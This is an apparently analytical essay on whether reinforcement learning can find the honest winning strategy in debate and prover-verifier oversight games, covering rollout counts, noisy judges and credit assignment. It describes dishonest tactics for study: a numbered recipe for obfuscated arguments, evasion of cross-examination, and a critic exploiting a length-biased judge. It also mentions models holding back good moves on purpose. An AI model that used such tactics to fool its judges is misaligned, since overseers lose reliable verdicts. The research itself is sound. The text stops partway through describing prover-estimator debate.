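# Whether reinforcement learning finds the honest strategy that would win an oversight game

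## Background: a strategy can win and still never be found

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue against each other, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. Debate is one of several oversight games, in which AI systems argue or prove something to a judge and are rewarded based on its verdict. Designers of these games try to choose rules that let an honest system beat a dishonest one if it plays well.

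Models learn to play oversight games mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and comes to do more of whatever earned reward. If the model never tries the honest argument that would have won, it is never rewarded for making it. Training may then produce a dishonest debater, or just a mediocre one, even though the rules would have let honesty win.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) describes the original version of the game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, and nobody assigns either of them the false side. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. After training,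 a developer can use the opening answers without running the debate, because the purpose of the debate was to make those answers good.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues stress that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. It may hold because a debate follows a single branch of a large tree of arguments, so a liar has to defend the whole tree while the opponent needs only one weak point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One system, the coder, submits a large change to a program. The other, the reviewer, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder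 cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A judge can check that last point quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

The reviewer needed a good deal of skill to pick the right function, input and step of the trace, and then to have an answer ready for the documentation. An honest line of play is a sequence of truthful moves like this one that would win if the debater played it in full.

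In the one machine experiment in the 2018 proposal, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. But neither player was trained. A search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. Honesty therefore had an advantage when both sides played strongly, but the experiment didn't test whether a trained model would learn to play that strongly.

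Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced prover-verifier games, a close relative of debate, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In these games, a powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played the game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier against a larger prover, which they prompted to be either "helpful" (convincing and correct) or "sneaky" (convincing and wrong).

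### Learning from a verdict

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has already been through pretraining and perhaps some fine-tuning on examples. At this stage it helps to think of the model as a policy, a probability distribution over what it says next. Training then runs in a loop:

1. Take a question and sample several rollouts from the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as one whole debate.
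2. Have the judge score each rollout.
3. Adjust the model so that rollouts that scored above average become more probable, and those below average less so.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A single model played both the solver and a critic of the solver's answer. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

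The aim of the loop is to raise expected reward over samples from the current policy, a point that matters a good deal in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Averaged over all the samples the policy might draw, the update is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,A(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(x)$$

Here $x$ ranges over possible rollouts, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $x$. The advantage $A(x)$ is the reward of $x$ minus the average reward, and $\nabla \log \pi(x)$ is the change to the model's parameters that makes $x$ more likely. Each rollout's contribution to the update is therefore weighted by $\pi(x)A(x)$. If an argument would win every time but the policy produces it only once in a billion attempts, it contributes about a billionth as much as it would if the policy produced it routinely.

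In practice, training estimates the whole sum from a handful of rollouts. Suppose it draws eight, of which two win (reward 1) and six lose (reward 0). The average is 0.25, so each winner has an advantage of 0.75 and each loser −0.25. If all eight lose, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) describes this limit for GRPO, a common training method that compares rollouts within a group in this way. A method that measured reward against some other baseline could make the sampled failures less likely, but that would not supply a right answer. The obvious remedy is to draw more rollouts, which takes more computation.

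Training therefore never directly strengthens a move that the model never samples, but it may do so indirectly. All of a model's moves depend on the same parameters, so practice at checking algebra in easy proofs might well make the model better at checking it in hard ones. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning without answer labels, provides some evidence for this. It follows 3,795 problems on which none of the model's first eight samples was correct. As training went on, the cumulative share of these problems with at least one correct answer in eight samples rose to about 65%.

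I would discount that number somewhat.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, so the model could probably solve many of these problems occasionally from the start, and a cumulative count can only go up. The paper also reports a cumulative average accuracy of about 49% on the same problems, which is harder to attribute to luck. Spillover can also do harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when the base model assigns little probability to correct solutions, training tends to reinforce its most confident responses, including wrong ones.

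### Three claims about honest play

Discussions of debate often treat three claims as one: that honest play wins at equilibrium, that a model of feasible size could compute that play, and that training arrives at it. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of debate both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also prove that an idealised version of debate, with optimal play and a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks, can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time.

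One example is counting the primes below some huge number. A debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The debater then splits it the same way, and so on until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The honest strategy wins, and the game takes only about 200 rounds for a 200-bit number. But the opponent can point to the false half only if it knows the true counts. The best known algorithm needs about $2^{100}$ steps to find them, so no feasible model could play this equilibrium.

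Later theoretical work addresses that problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 targets obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate with feasible computation. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other assigns them probabilities. An honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's, provided that a sound argument exists whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined this stability condition wrongly.

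Even complete success on that front would not address whether training can find the winning strategy. A password that takes a second to type may take centuries to guess. A winning argument can likewise be easy to produce for a model that has learned it, but very hard to find by sampling.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat these claims separately. They set out what a developer would have to argue to show that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument requires that efficient equilibrium policies exist, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to a global equilibrium, where no change of policy, however large, would help either player much. Diminishing returns from training are evidence that it has converged, but they have much less evidence that it has converged close to a global equilibrium. They point out that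 equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but concede that debate is not such a game. They also lack good evidence against training getting stuck at a poor local optimum. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the same gap in its research agenda. The theoretical guarantees concern equilibria, so someone still has to give a reason to believe that a model whose training has converged is at one.

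In prover-verifier games, too, a reliable proof protocol can be an equilibrium without any guarantee that training will find it. Anil and colleagues found that such protocols are equilibria in only three of the eight versions of the game they analysed. Separately, they showed that gradient methods reach those equilibria in a toy problem where the prover sends a single symbol. For full-sized neural networks, Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently.

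*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a small example in which training can actually fail to find a winning strategy. A model has to choose between two sub-tasks. The right choice always leads to full reward, while consistently making the wrong choice earns reward half the time. The model can represent a perfect policy, but training finds it only if the base model already makes the right choice often enough. Otherwise, the wrong choice is rewarded often enough that training strengthens it.

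Even if training reaches a good equilibrium, it may not stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. The researchers take some hope from the success of self-play in games such as Go, but know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge.

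The experiments of Kenton and colleagues are the most encouraging recent evidence that debate training can help. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. They had to limit the length of critiques to get this result. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. There may have been no honest defence that could beat a long attack before that judge, or a good defence may have existed that the solver never found. The reward curve alone would not distinguish these cases. The first would require a better judge or better rules, and the second a better search.

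The question here is whether training finds the honest strategy, so the amount of computation honest play needs is relevant only where it affects how hard that strategy is to find. Buhl and colleagues ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a trained model is not missing much reward that untried strategies would earn. They ask for these mainly because a model might hold back good moves on purpose, but any model can also fail to find good play without intending to.

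### A forty-step proof with one wrong step

Suppose a system submits a forty-step proof in which only step 27 is unsound. That step divides both sides of an equation by $a - b$, but nothing earlier in the proof rules out $a = b$, in which case the conclusion is false. One debater defends the proof and the other criticises it. The judge has time to check one step closely, but not all forty.

The honest critic must locate step 27 and show why it fails by naming the case $a = b$ and pointing out that the theorem's assumptions allow it. The critic must also stay on this point when the defender replies. A dishonest defender need only say that each step is standard. The defender could say this about any proof without understanding it, and here it is true of thirty-nine of the forty steps. This reply is a plausible false argument, meaning an argument that the judge tends to accept even though its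 conclusion is wrong.

Irving and colleagues discuss a much larger case, a proof thousands of pages long in which one debater names a particular lemma as the first mistake. Having committed itself to the *first* mistake, that debater cannot retreat to another step when the judge finds this one sound. The same rule would suit the forty-step proof. Anyone who looks at step 27 with the right suspicion can see what is wrong with it, so honest play wins and a feasible model could manage it. Only the search is in doubt, and it can miss the honest line in three ways:

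1. The critic never samples it. In every rollout it complains of missing detail, or attacks step 12, which is sound. No reward ever attaches to naming step 27.
2. The critic samples it but plays it badly, and loses. It names step 27 and says that the algebra is wrong. The defender shows that the algebra is right, and the judge sides with the defender. The whole rollout now has a negative advantage, so training makes the critic less likely to name step 27 next time, although that was the one good move it made.
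3. The honest line wins too rarely for the model to learn it. Once in several thousand debates the critic gets everything right and wins, and training strengthens that line a little. Meanwhile a vague complaint about rigour wins a third of the time, and training strengthens it at nearly every step. By the time the honest line would have come up again, it may be rarer than when training began.

More rollouts help a critic that has not yet tried step 27, but they do little for one that tries it and argues badly, because each further loss makes the critic less likely to try that step again.

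## Estimate how often training will see an honest win

How many rollouts the critic needs depends mostly on how many things have to go right in the same debate. Call a rollout an honest win if the model plays an honest line in full and the judge rewards it. Suppose this takes $k$ correct moves, and the policy makes each one with probability $q$. The chance of an honest win in one rollout is then

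$$s = q^k$$

and the first one arrives after $1/s$ rollouts on average. A policy that finds the right move four times out of five sounds competent. At $q = 0.8$, though, honest wins become rare quickly as the exchange gets longer:

| Correct moves needed | Chance of an honest win | Average rollouts until the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 9 |
| 20 | 1.15% | 87 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 7,500 |

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one honest win, training needs about three times the average number of rollouts per win, or about 22,500 for a line of forty moves. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) makes the same point about new proofs, which a model is unlikely to find by chance if it only samples from its current policy. The number of samples it needs depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model already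 gives to the responses of an optimal policy.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

A move here is anything that loses the game if it goes wrong, so $k$ need not match the length of the disputed material. The critic of the forty-step proof has to get only about four moves right. If it picks out step 27 in 2% of rollouts and manages each of the other three moves 80% of the time, it wins about 1% of the time. Because of the one hard move, it wins about as rarely as it would with twenty moves at 80% each.

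The formula also assumes that moves succeed or fail independently. A model that handles one move well will probably handle the next one well too, because the question suits it. Suppose $q$ is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.65 on the other half. The average is still 0.8, but with twenty moves the overall rate of honest wins is 18%, over fifteen times what the simple formula gives. Nearly all of those wins fall on the easy half. On the hard half there is one in about 5,500 rollouts, so honest play can almost never succeed during training on many questions even when the average win rate is healthy.

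Recovery from mistakes matters even more. If a debater notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, its effective success rate per move is $q + (1-q)r$. Repairing half of them raises that rate from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance of getting through forty moves from one in 7,500 to one in 68. A debater may be less able to recover than a model working alone, since its opponent can quote the mistake back at it. The rule that commits a critic to naming the *first* error forbids one kind of recovery.

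Small gains in $q$ compound in the same way. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.82 makes a forty-move win 2.7 times as likely, which is why practice on other questions can help so much if it carries over. But some moves won't improve with practice. *Writeup*, a 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues about OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, gives the example of an argument over whether a string of bits with some property exists. The honest debater has good reason to think that it does, but doesn't know the string. The opponent splits the possible strings into two halves and claims that neither contains one with the property, and the honest debater has to guess which half the claim is wrong about. Each guess has $q = 0.5$, so twenty in a row succeed about once in a million attempts. Unless the model can compute the string, $q$ stays at 0.5 no matter how much the model explores.

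A developer who has an honest line written out can estimate $s$ without waiting for a win. The developer places the model at each point along the line, with all the earlier moves correct, samples the next move fifty times and records how often it continues the line. For forty moves this takes 2,000 short samples, and the product of the forty rates estimates $s$. If a move never appears in its fifty samples, the developer learns only that it is probably rarer than 6%. The product also covers only the written line, so the true figure would be higher if other honest lines also win.

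### Groups in which every rollout scores alike

GRPO, the method that compares rollouts within a group, also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in that group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the advantage of rollout $g$ as

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

where $r_g$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If four rollouts out of eight win, each winner has an advantage of about 1. A lone winner has an advantage of about 2.65. A group in which all eight score the same still contributes nothing.

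In a run with 64 questions per training step and 8 rollouts per question, on a task that rewards only honest wins, the chance that a group contains at least one honest win is $1-(1-s)^8$. With twenty moves and $q = 0.8$, this is 8.9%, so about 5.7 of the 64 groups provide some signal at each step. With forty moves, it is about 0.1%, or one group every fifteen steps, and the policy learns nothing from the other fourteen. Dividing the same 512 rollouts into fewer, larger groups would not help much, because the expected number of honest wins per step would still be 0.07.

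Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. They note that groups in which every response gets the same reward are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Some methods filter out these groups, which give no training signal, so they don't dilute the update, but filtering can't add honest wins. Gupta and Joshi also cite work showing that group comparison systematically underestimates the advantage of good responses to hard questions, which is where crediting a rare honest win would matter most.

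Rad and colleagues work out how quickly a rare success should grow once training does pick it up. With a perfect judge and, in effect, unlimited rollouts, they find

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\, s^{3/2}(1-s)^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Starting from a small value $s_0$, the policy needs a time of roughly $2/(\eta\sqrt{s_0})$ to reach a success rate of one half. Going from twenty moves to forty makes an honest win 87 times rarer, but by this formula it lengthens training only about ninefold, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a success more the rarer it is.

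In real runs, the increase in the time needed will probably be larger, closer to 87-fold. In a group of eight, a lone winner's advantage cannot exceed 2.65 however rare the win is, so the time needed grows almost in proportion to the rarity. The model also leaves out anything the policy learns from other questions, and it predicts no progress at $s = 0$.

### A debate always has a winner

On a proof task that gives a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, rare success means that most attempts provide no learning signal. The run wastes computation, but the policy and the estimate of $1/q^k$ stay roughly the same.

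Debate differs because it is zero-sum. The judge picks a winner every time, so one debater is rewarded even if neither said anything worth rewarding. A group of eight debates provides no training signal only when the same side wins all eight. Whenever both sides win some, training reinforces whatever the winners did.

Suppose, as before, that the vague complaint about rigour wins a third of the time, and that an honest win needs forty moves. About 96% of groups then contain both wins and losses, which is 61 of the 64 groups at each step. In the fifteen steps or so that it takes to produce one group with an honest win, about 900 groups will have made the vague complaint more likely. This training can make the honest line even rarer, so $1/q^k$ measured on the base model can greatly underestimate the wait for a first honest win in a debate.

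The opponent also affects $q$. In the free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues ran first, the dishonest debater could often ignore a request to discuss one part of its argument, pretend to misunderstand it, or reply with a new question, so the honest debater might make the right move and gain nothing. They responded with stricter formats in which each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim. Such a format raises $q$ without changing the model, although every extra round adds to $k$. In self-play the opponent is learning too, so the honest side's chances can fall even if its own play stays the same.

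### Working out which moves earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which moves in a rollout caused its reward. The basic method does not solve this problem and applies the same advantage to every move. A critic that names step 27 and then loses therefore becomes less likely to name it again. If a critic wins despite two misleading remarks, those remarks become more likely too.

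Over enough rollouts this corrects itself, since good moves turn up more often in winning rollouts. The less a single move matters, the more rollouts it takes. Suppose the two sides are about evenly matched, and a move raises the chance of winning by $\delta$. If half the rollouts contain the move, it takes about $4/\delta^2$ rollouts to distinguish its effect from chance at two standard errors. That is 100 rollouts for a move that adds 20 percentage points and 1,600 for one that adds 5. If the policy seldom tries the move, it takes more.

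Longer debates tend to make this worse, because each move usually has less effect on the outcome and the update sums more terms, each with its own random variation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes end-of-task reward as becoming sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. The usual response is to reward intermediate steps.

Theorists have tried to establish how much a learner really loses by seeing only the final outcome. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable reward after a number of rollouts on the order of

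$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

leaving aside logarithmic terms and a factor for how rich a class of models the learner considers. Here $H$ is the number of steps. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is a property of the task, and roughly measures how many different situations the learner would have to sample to be ready for whatever any policy might do. By this formula, a debate of twice the length needs eight times as many rollouts if coverability stays the same. Per-step rewards would save only about one factor of $H$.

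That looks far better than $1/q^k$, which is squared when the length doubles. The main reason is that this algorithm explores deliberately rather than by chance. In each round it chooses the policy that would be best under the most favourable assumptions its data still allow, so it tries play that it has not yet ruled out. Chen and colleagues concede that this optimisation is computationally inefficient. The training loops used for debate don't do it and just sample from the current policy. Coverability could also bring back the exponential dependence on length, because every different exchange in a debate is a new situation and the number of possible exchanges multiplies with each move.

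A short debate may still be hard to learn from outcome-only reward. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues prove that outcome-only reward can be exponentially worse than a reward at each step, even in a game of two steps. They construct problems, each described by $d$ numbers, that a learner can solve in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rollouts if it sees a reward at each step. If it sees only the total reward, the number of rollouts it needs grows exponentially with $d$.

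Results are more favorable for offline learning, where the model learns from a fixed collection of past rollouts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that under suitable conditions, outcome reward can match step-by-step reward up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, $H$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces the gap to a single extra factor of $H$. But one of the conditions Jia and colleagues need is that the collection covers good play well enough, and a debater that has never played the honest line has no such collection.

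Direct evidence from debate is limited. In 2026 experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, weaker judges slowed the recovery of correct answers in one set-up, and longer debates slowed it in another. The researchers traced the effect of length mainly to improvements no longer carrying over between topics, rather than to sparse reward.

### What a noisy judge costs

So far the judge has recognised every honest win. Suppose instead that it rewards an honest win with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and rewards anything else with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The average reward for an honest win then exceeds the average for other play by

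$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

With a perfect judge the difference would be 1. Rad and colleagues show that the sign of $J$ sets the direction of learning in their model. If $J$ is positive but below 1, training still moves the policy towards correct play, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. If $J$ is zero the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative training makes the policy worse.

To see what this costs in samples, write $\tilde r$ for the reward that the judge gives. The quantity

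$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

equals the true reward on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses this correction in training. Dividing by $J$ multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$, and averaging over $n$ rollouts divides it by $n$. To recover the original precision, training needs about $1/J^2$ times as many rollouts. A judge that rewards 80% of honest wins and 20% of everything else has $J = 0.6$ and needs 2.8 times as many. At 60% and 40%, $J$ is 0.2 and the factor is 25.

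Gupta and Joshi report that a language model checking answers to competition mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Its $J$ is about 0.5, which suggests that training would take four times as long as with an error-free checker.

The fourfold estimate is much too low when honest wins are rare, because the $1/J^2$ rule assumes that the raw rewards vary about as much with either judge. A perfect judge then gives almost every rollout zero, so its rewards vary very little, while the noisy judge rewards a third of the failures. Measuring a 1.15% rate of honest wins with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate would take about 8,600 rollouts with the perfect judge and about 670,000 with the noisy one, or 78 times as many. Fewer than 3% of the noisy judge's rewards would go to honest wins, and with a forty-move line the share would be one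 in 3,000.

Experiments with noisy rewards look more encouraging than this, probably because success is more common in them. In one result from the review, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, already solved 4.8% of competition mathematics problems before training. It reached 72.0% even though the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed. In the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$.

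Asking the judge several times, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes, averages out errors that differ between votes but not errors the votes share. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much independent information as two. They also describe a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If debate judges err in the same pattern, they will reject about half the honest wins on the hardest questions, where honest wins are scarcest.

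All of this treats the judge's errors as random. But some errors depend on a feature of the argument that the policy can learn to produce, such as a confident opening. A policy that finds such a feature has another way to win, which training will strengthen.

### No reward for being less dishonest

An all-or-nothing judge gives a half-honest debater no reason to become three-quarters honest. Barnes and colleagues raise this concern about their own rules, which included cross-examination. This let a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate and show the judge any answer that contradicted the opponent's later claims. They told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there was convincing evidence that it had lied or misled. If honest play then beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy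 is to be honest, regardless of what the judge does when both debaters lie.

This matters a lot for training, because at first neither debater is fully honest in nearly every debate. With twenty moves each and $q = 0.8$, the chance that at least one of the two plays a fully honest line is about 2%. The judge's assumption is false in the other 98% of debates. The post warns that such a judge may not "reliably reward being less dishonest". There would then be no gradient towards honesty, meaning no small change to the policy would make it both more honest and better rewarded. If a debater went from making honest moves half the time to 60% of the time, its chance of making twenty in a row would rise from one in a million to one in 27,000, and both are almost certainly too rare to affect training.

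A reader replied in the comments that there might still be a gradient toward honesty. If many debates between dishonest debaters end when one catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. If one debater tells a catchable lie in 10% of its moves and the other in 20%, the first should win about two-thirds of the debates that end this way. Halving the rate of lies would therefore raise a debater's win rate long before either debater could get through twenty honest moves.

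That seems right, but it relies on each debater being able to spot the other's lies, which is the skill that the critic of the forty-step proof still lacks. The same reader adds that a cornered debater will argue that the point is irrelevant, so much depends on how strict the judge is about side issues. The reward is for telling fewer *catchable* lies, so a debater can also earn it by being vague. A general complaint about rigour contains very little that an opponent could expose as false.

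Before training, a developer can check whether a particular judge provides this gradient by showing it debates in which both sides make false claims, but one makes fewer, and counting how often it prefers the side with fewer. If it does so about half the time, the policy will have to find a fully honest strategy before it gets any reward for honesty.

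## Compare the honest argument with the plausible false one

Even when a model could easily learn to play honestly, it may instead learn a strategy that earns reward sooner. A trainer therefore has to compare the honest argument with the best false one while the model is still bad at both.

### A race between two strategies

Suppose a debater has only two ways to play, an honest line and a plausible false argument. Let $p_t$ be the share of its rollouts that follow the honest line at training step $t$, and let $w_H$ and $w_F$ be the rates at which the two lines win. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of honest to false play by the exponential of the difference in win rate:

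$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\; e^{\,w_H - w_F}$$

Honest play starts at 5% of rollouts. It would win 90% of the time with practice, but the debater is still unskilled at it and wins only 30%, while the plausible false argument wins 60%. Each training step therefore cuts the odds of honest play by about a quarter, and its share falls to about 0.26% after ten steps. If unskilled honest play won 70% of the time, its share would instead rise to about 12.5% after ten steps and about half after thirty.

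| Honest win rate (false line: 60%) | Honest share after 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 51% |
| 90% (already practised) | 51% | 99.8% |

These figures come from a model rather than a measurement. A real run also has a learning rate, so ten steps here don't correspond to any particular number of real steps. Plain policy-gradient updates would change how often a rare strategy is used more slowly, because they weight each rollout by its probability. But whether the strategy becomes more or less common depends only on which argument wins more often at the time.

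A losing strategy also gets very little practice. With 512 rollouts per step, as in the earlier example, the debater plays the honest line about 26 times in the first step. If its win rate stays at 30%, it plays that line only about 100 times in total, however long the run lasts. Honest play disappears unless the win rate rises above 60% within those attempts. If honest play started at 20% of rollouts instead of 5%, the debater would get about 430 attempts, which might be enough to learn from, but the share would still fall until the win rate improved.

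Before training, a developer can show the judge a batch of the model's first attempts at honest play and a batch of its most plausible false arguments, each with an opponent's reply, and count how often each kind wins.

### What makes honest play harder or easier to find

The honest critic of the forty-step proof can object only to step 27. A dishonest critic can object to any of the other thirty-nine steps, or to the proof in general, so it has far more arguments to choose from. It can also make false claims that sound right, while everything the honest critic says has to be true.

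Honest play may also require a debater to turn a hunch into reasons. An experienced reader of the proof might suspect a problem around step 27 long before they can explain why, and a judge has no good way to reward that suspicion. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts may rest on experience with many cases, and a debater has to justify those concepts from scratch or argue without them.

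For this reason, the honest arguments became long in their experiments, which used human debaters and physics questions. Two of the argument trees had about thirty claims each, with less than half of each written out. At the ends of the branches, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Buhl and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI systems. Knowledge that a model has learned as heuristics may need a very large argument tree when written out as deductions. They give this as a reason training might take unrealistically long to reach the honest equilibrium. Some truths may have no such tree at all, because people or models can learn them only from many examples. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely in AI research, where taste and choices of plan are hard to defend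 by deduction.

Honest play also has advantages. Most pretraining text was written by people who believed what they wrote, so a base model probably produces the usual reasons for a true claim more readily than equally good reasons for any particular false one. A truthful debater can also stay consistent by describing the facts, without having to make invented details agree with one another. Cross-examination makes consistency harder for a liar, because it must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed account to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

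A single exposed lie may then lose the debate. In the forty-step proof, the critic refutes the defender's assurance that every step is standard by showing that $a = b$ is possible. But this only helps an honest critic that can find the lie and show it to a judge who will penalise it.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the two-strategy example, honest play would have won if the debater had practised it. With an obfuscated argument, practice may not help at all. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their human debates after they had changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. A dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They describe the method roughly as follows:

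1. Start from the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several false subclaims that it can treat as established, which make the false conclusion easy to defend. It doesn't know which subclaims are false, so questioning it can't reveal them. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the error.

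That reply doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can also give it in response to a long, sound argument. Any single step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

A number that is hard to factor gives a cleaner example. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge, is prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors in two, and says that neither half contains one. The honest debater knows that one half does, but to say which, it would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If it could do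 this reliably at every split, it could factor the number.

If the honest debater guesses instead, it has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row. Otherwise the debate ends at a range that contains no factor, and the judge sides with the liar.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in that proof is therefore good evidence that it contains none, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They saw no comparable way to tell the two sides apart in the physics debates.

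As with the unknown string of bits, each choice of half stays a guess however much the model explores. The refutation of the forty-step proof is also rare, but exploration can find it. A critic that has once won by naming step 27 can do it again, and the habit of checking for division by zero will help with other proofs. A developer who confuses these cases may run many rollouts that cannot succeed, or give up on a search that would have succeeded with more of them.

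A developer could test whether refutations are merely rare or beyond the model's ability by planting flaws in many sound arguments and training the model on the refutations of half of them. If the model then gets better at finding flaws in the other half, the refutations were merely rare. If its success stays at chance even with much more computation per attempt, it may be unable to find them. The test is somewhat optimistic, because a planted flaw is probably easier to find than one whose author doesn't know where it is.

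It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise between AI systems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the human debates suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. UK AISI regards the problem as proof that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games, but in 2025 it still listed whether such arguments appear in practice as an open problem.

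### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side can win without locating the flaw. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to them, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
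3. The prover can say that the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high or too low. It gains if it has the direction right and loses if it has it wrong, in proportion to the gap between the earlier probability and the one that the subclaims now imply.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two go through the same steps with it. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

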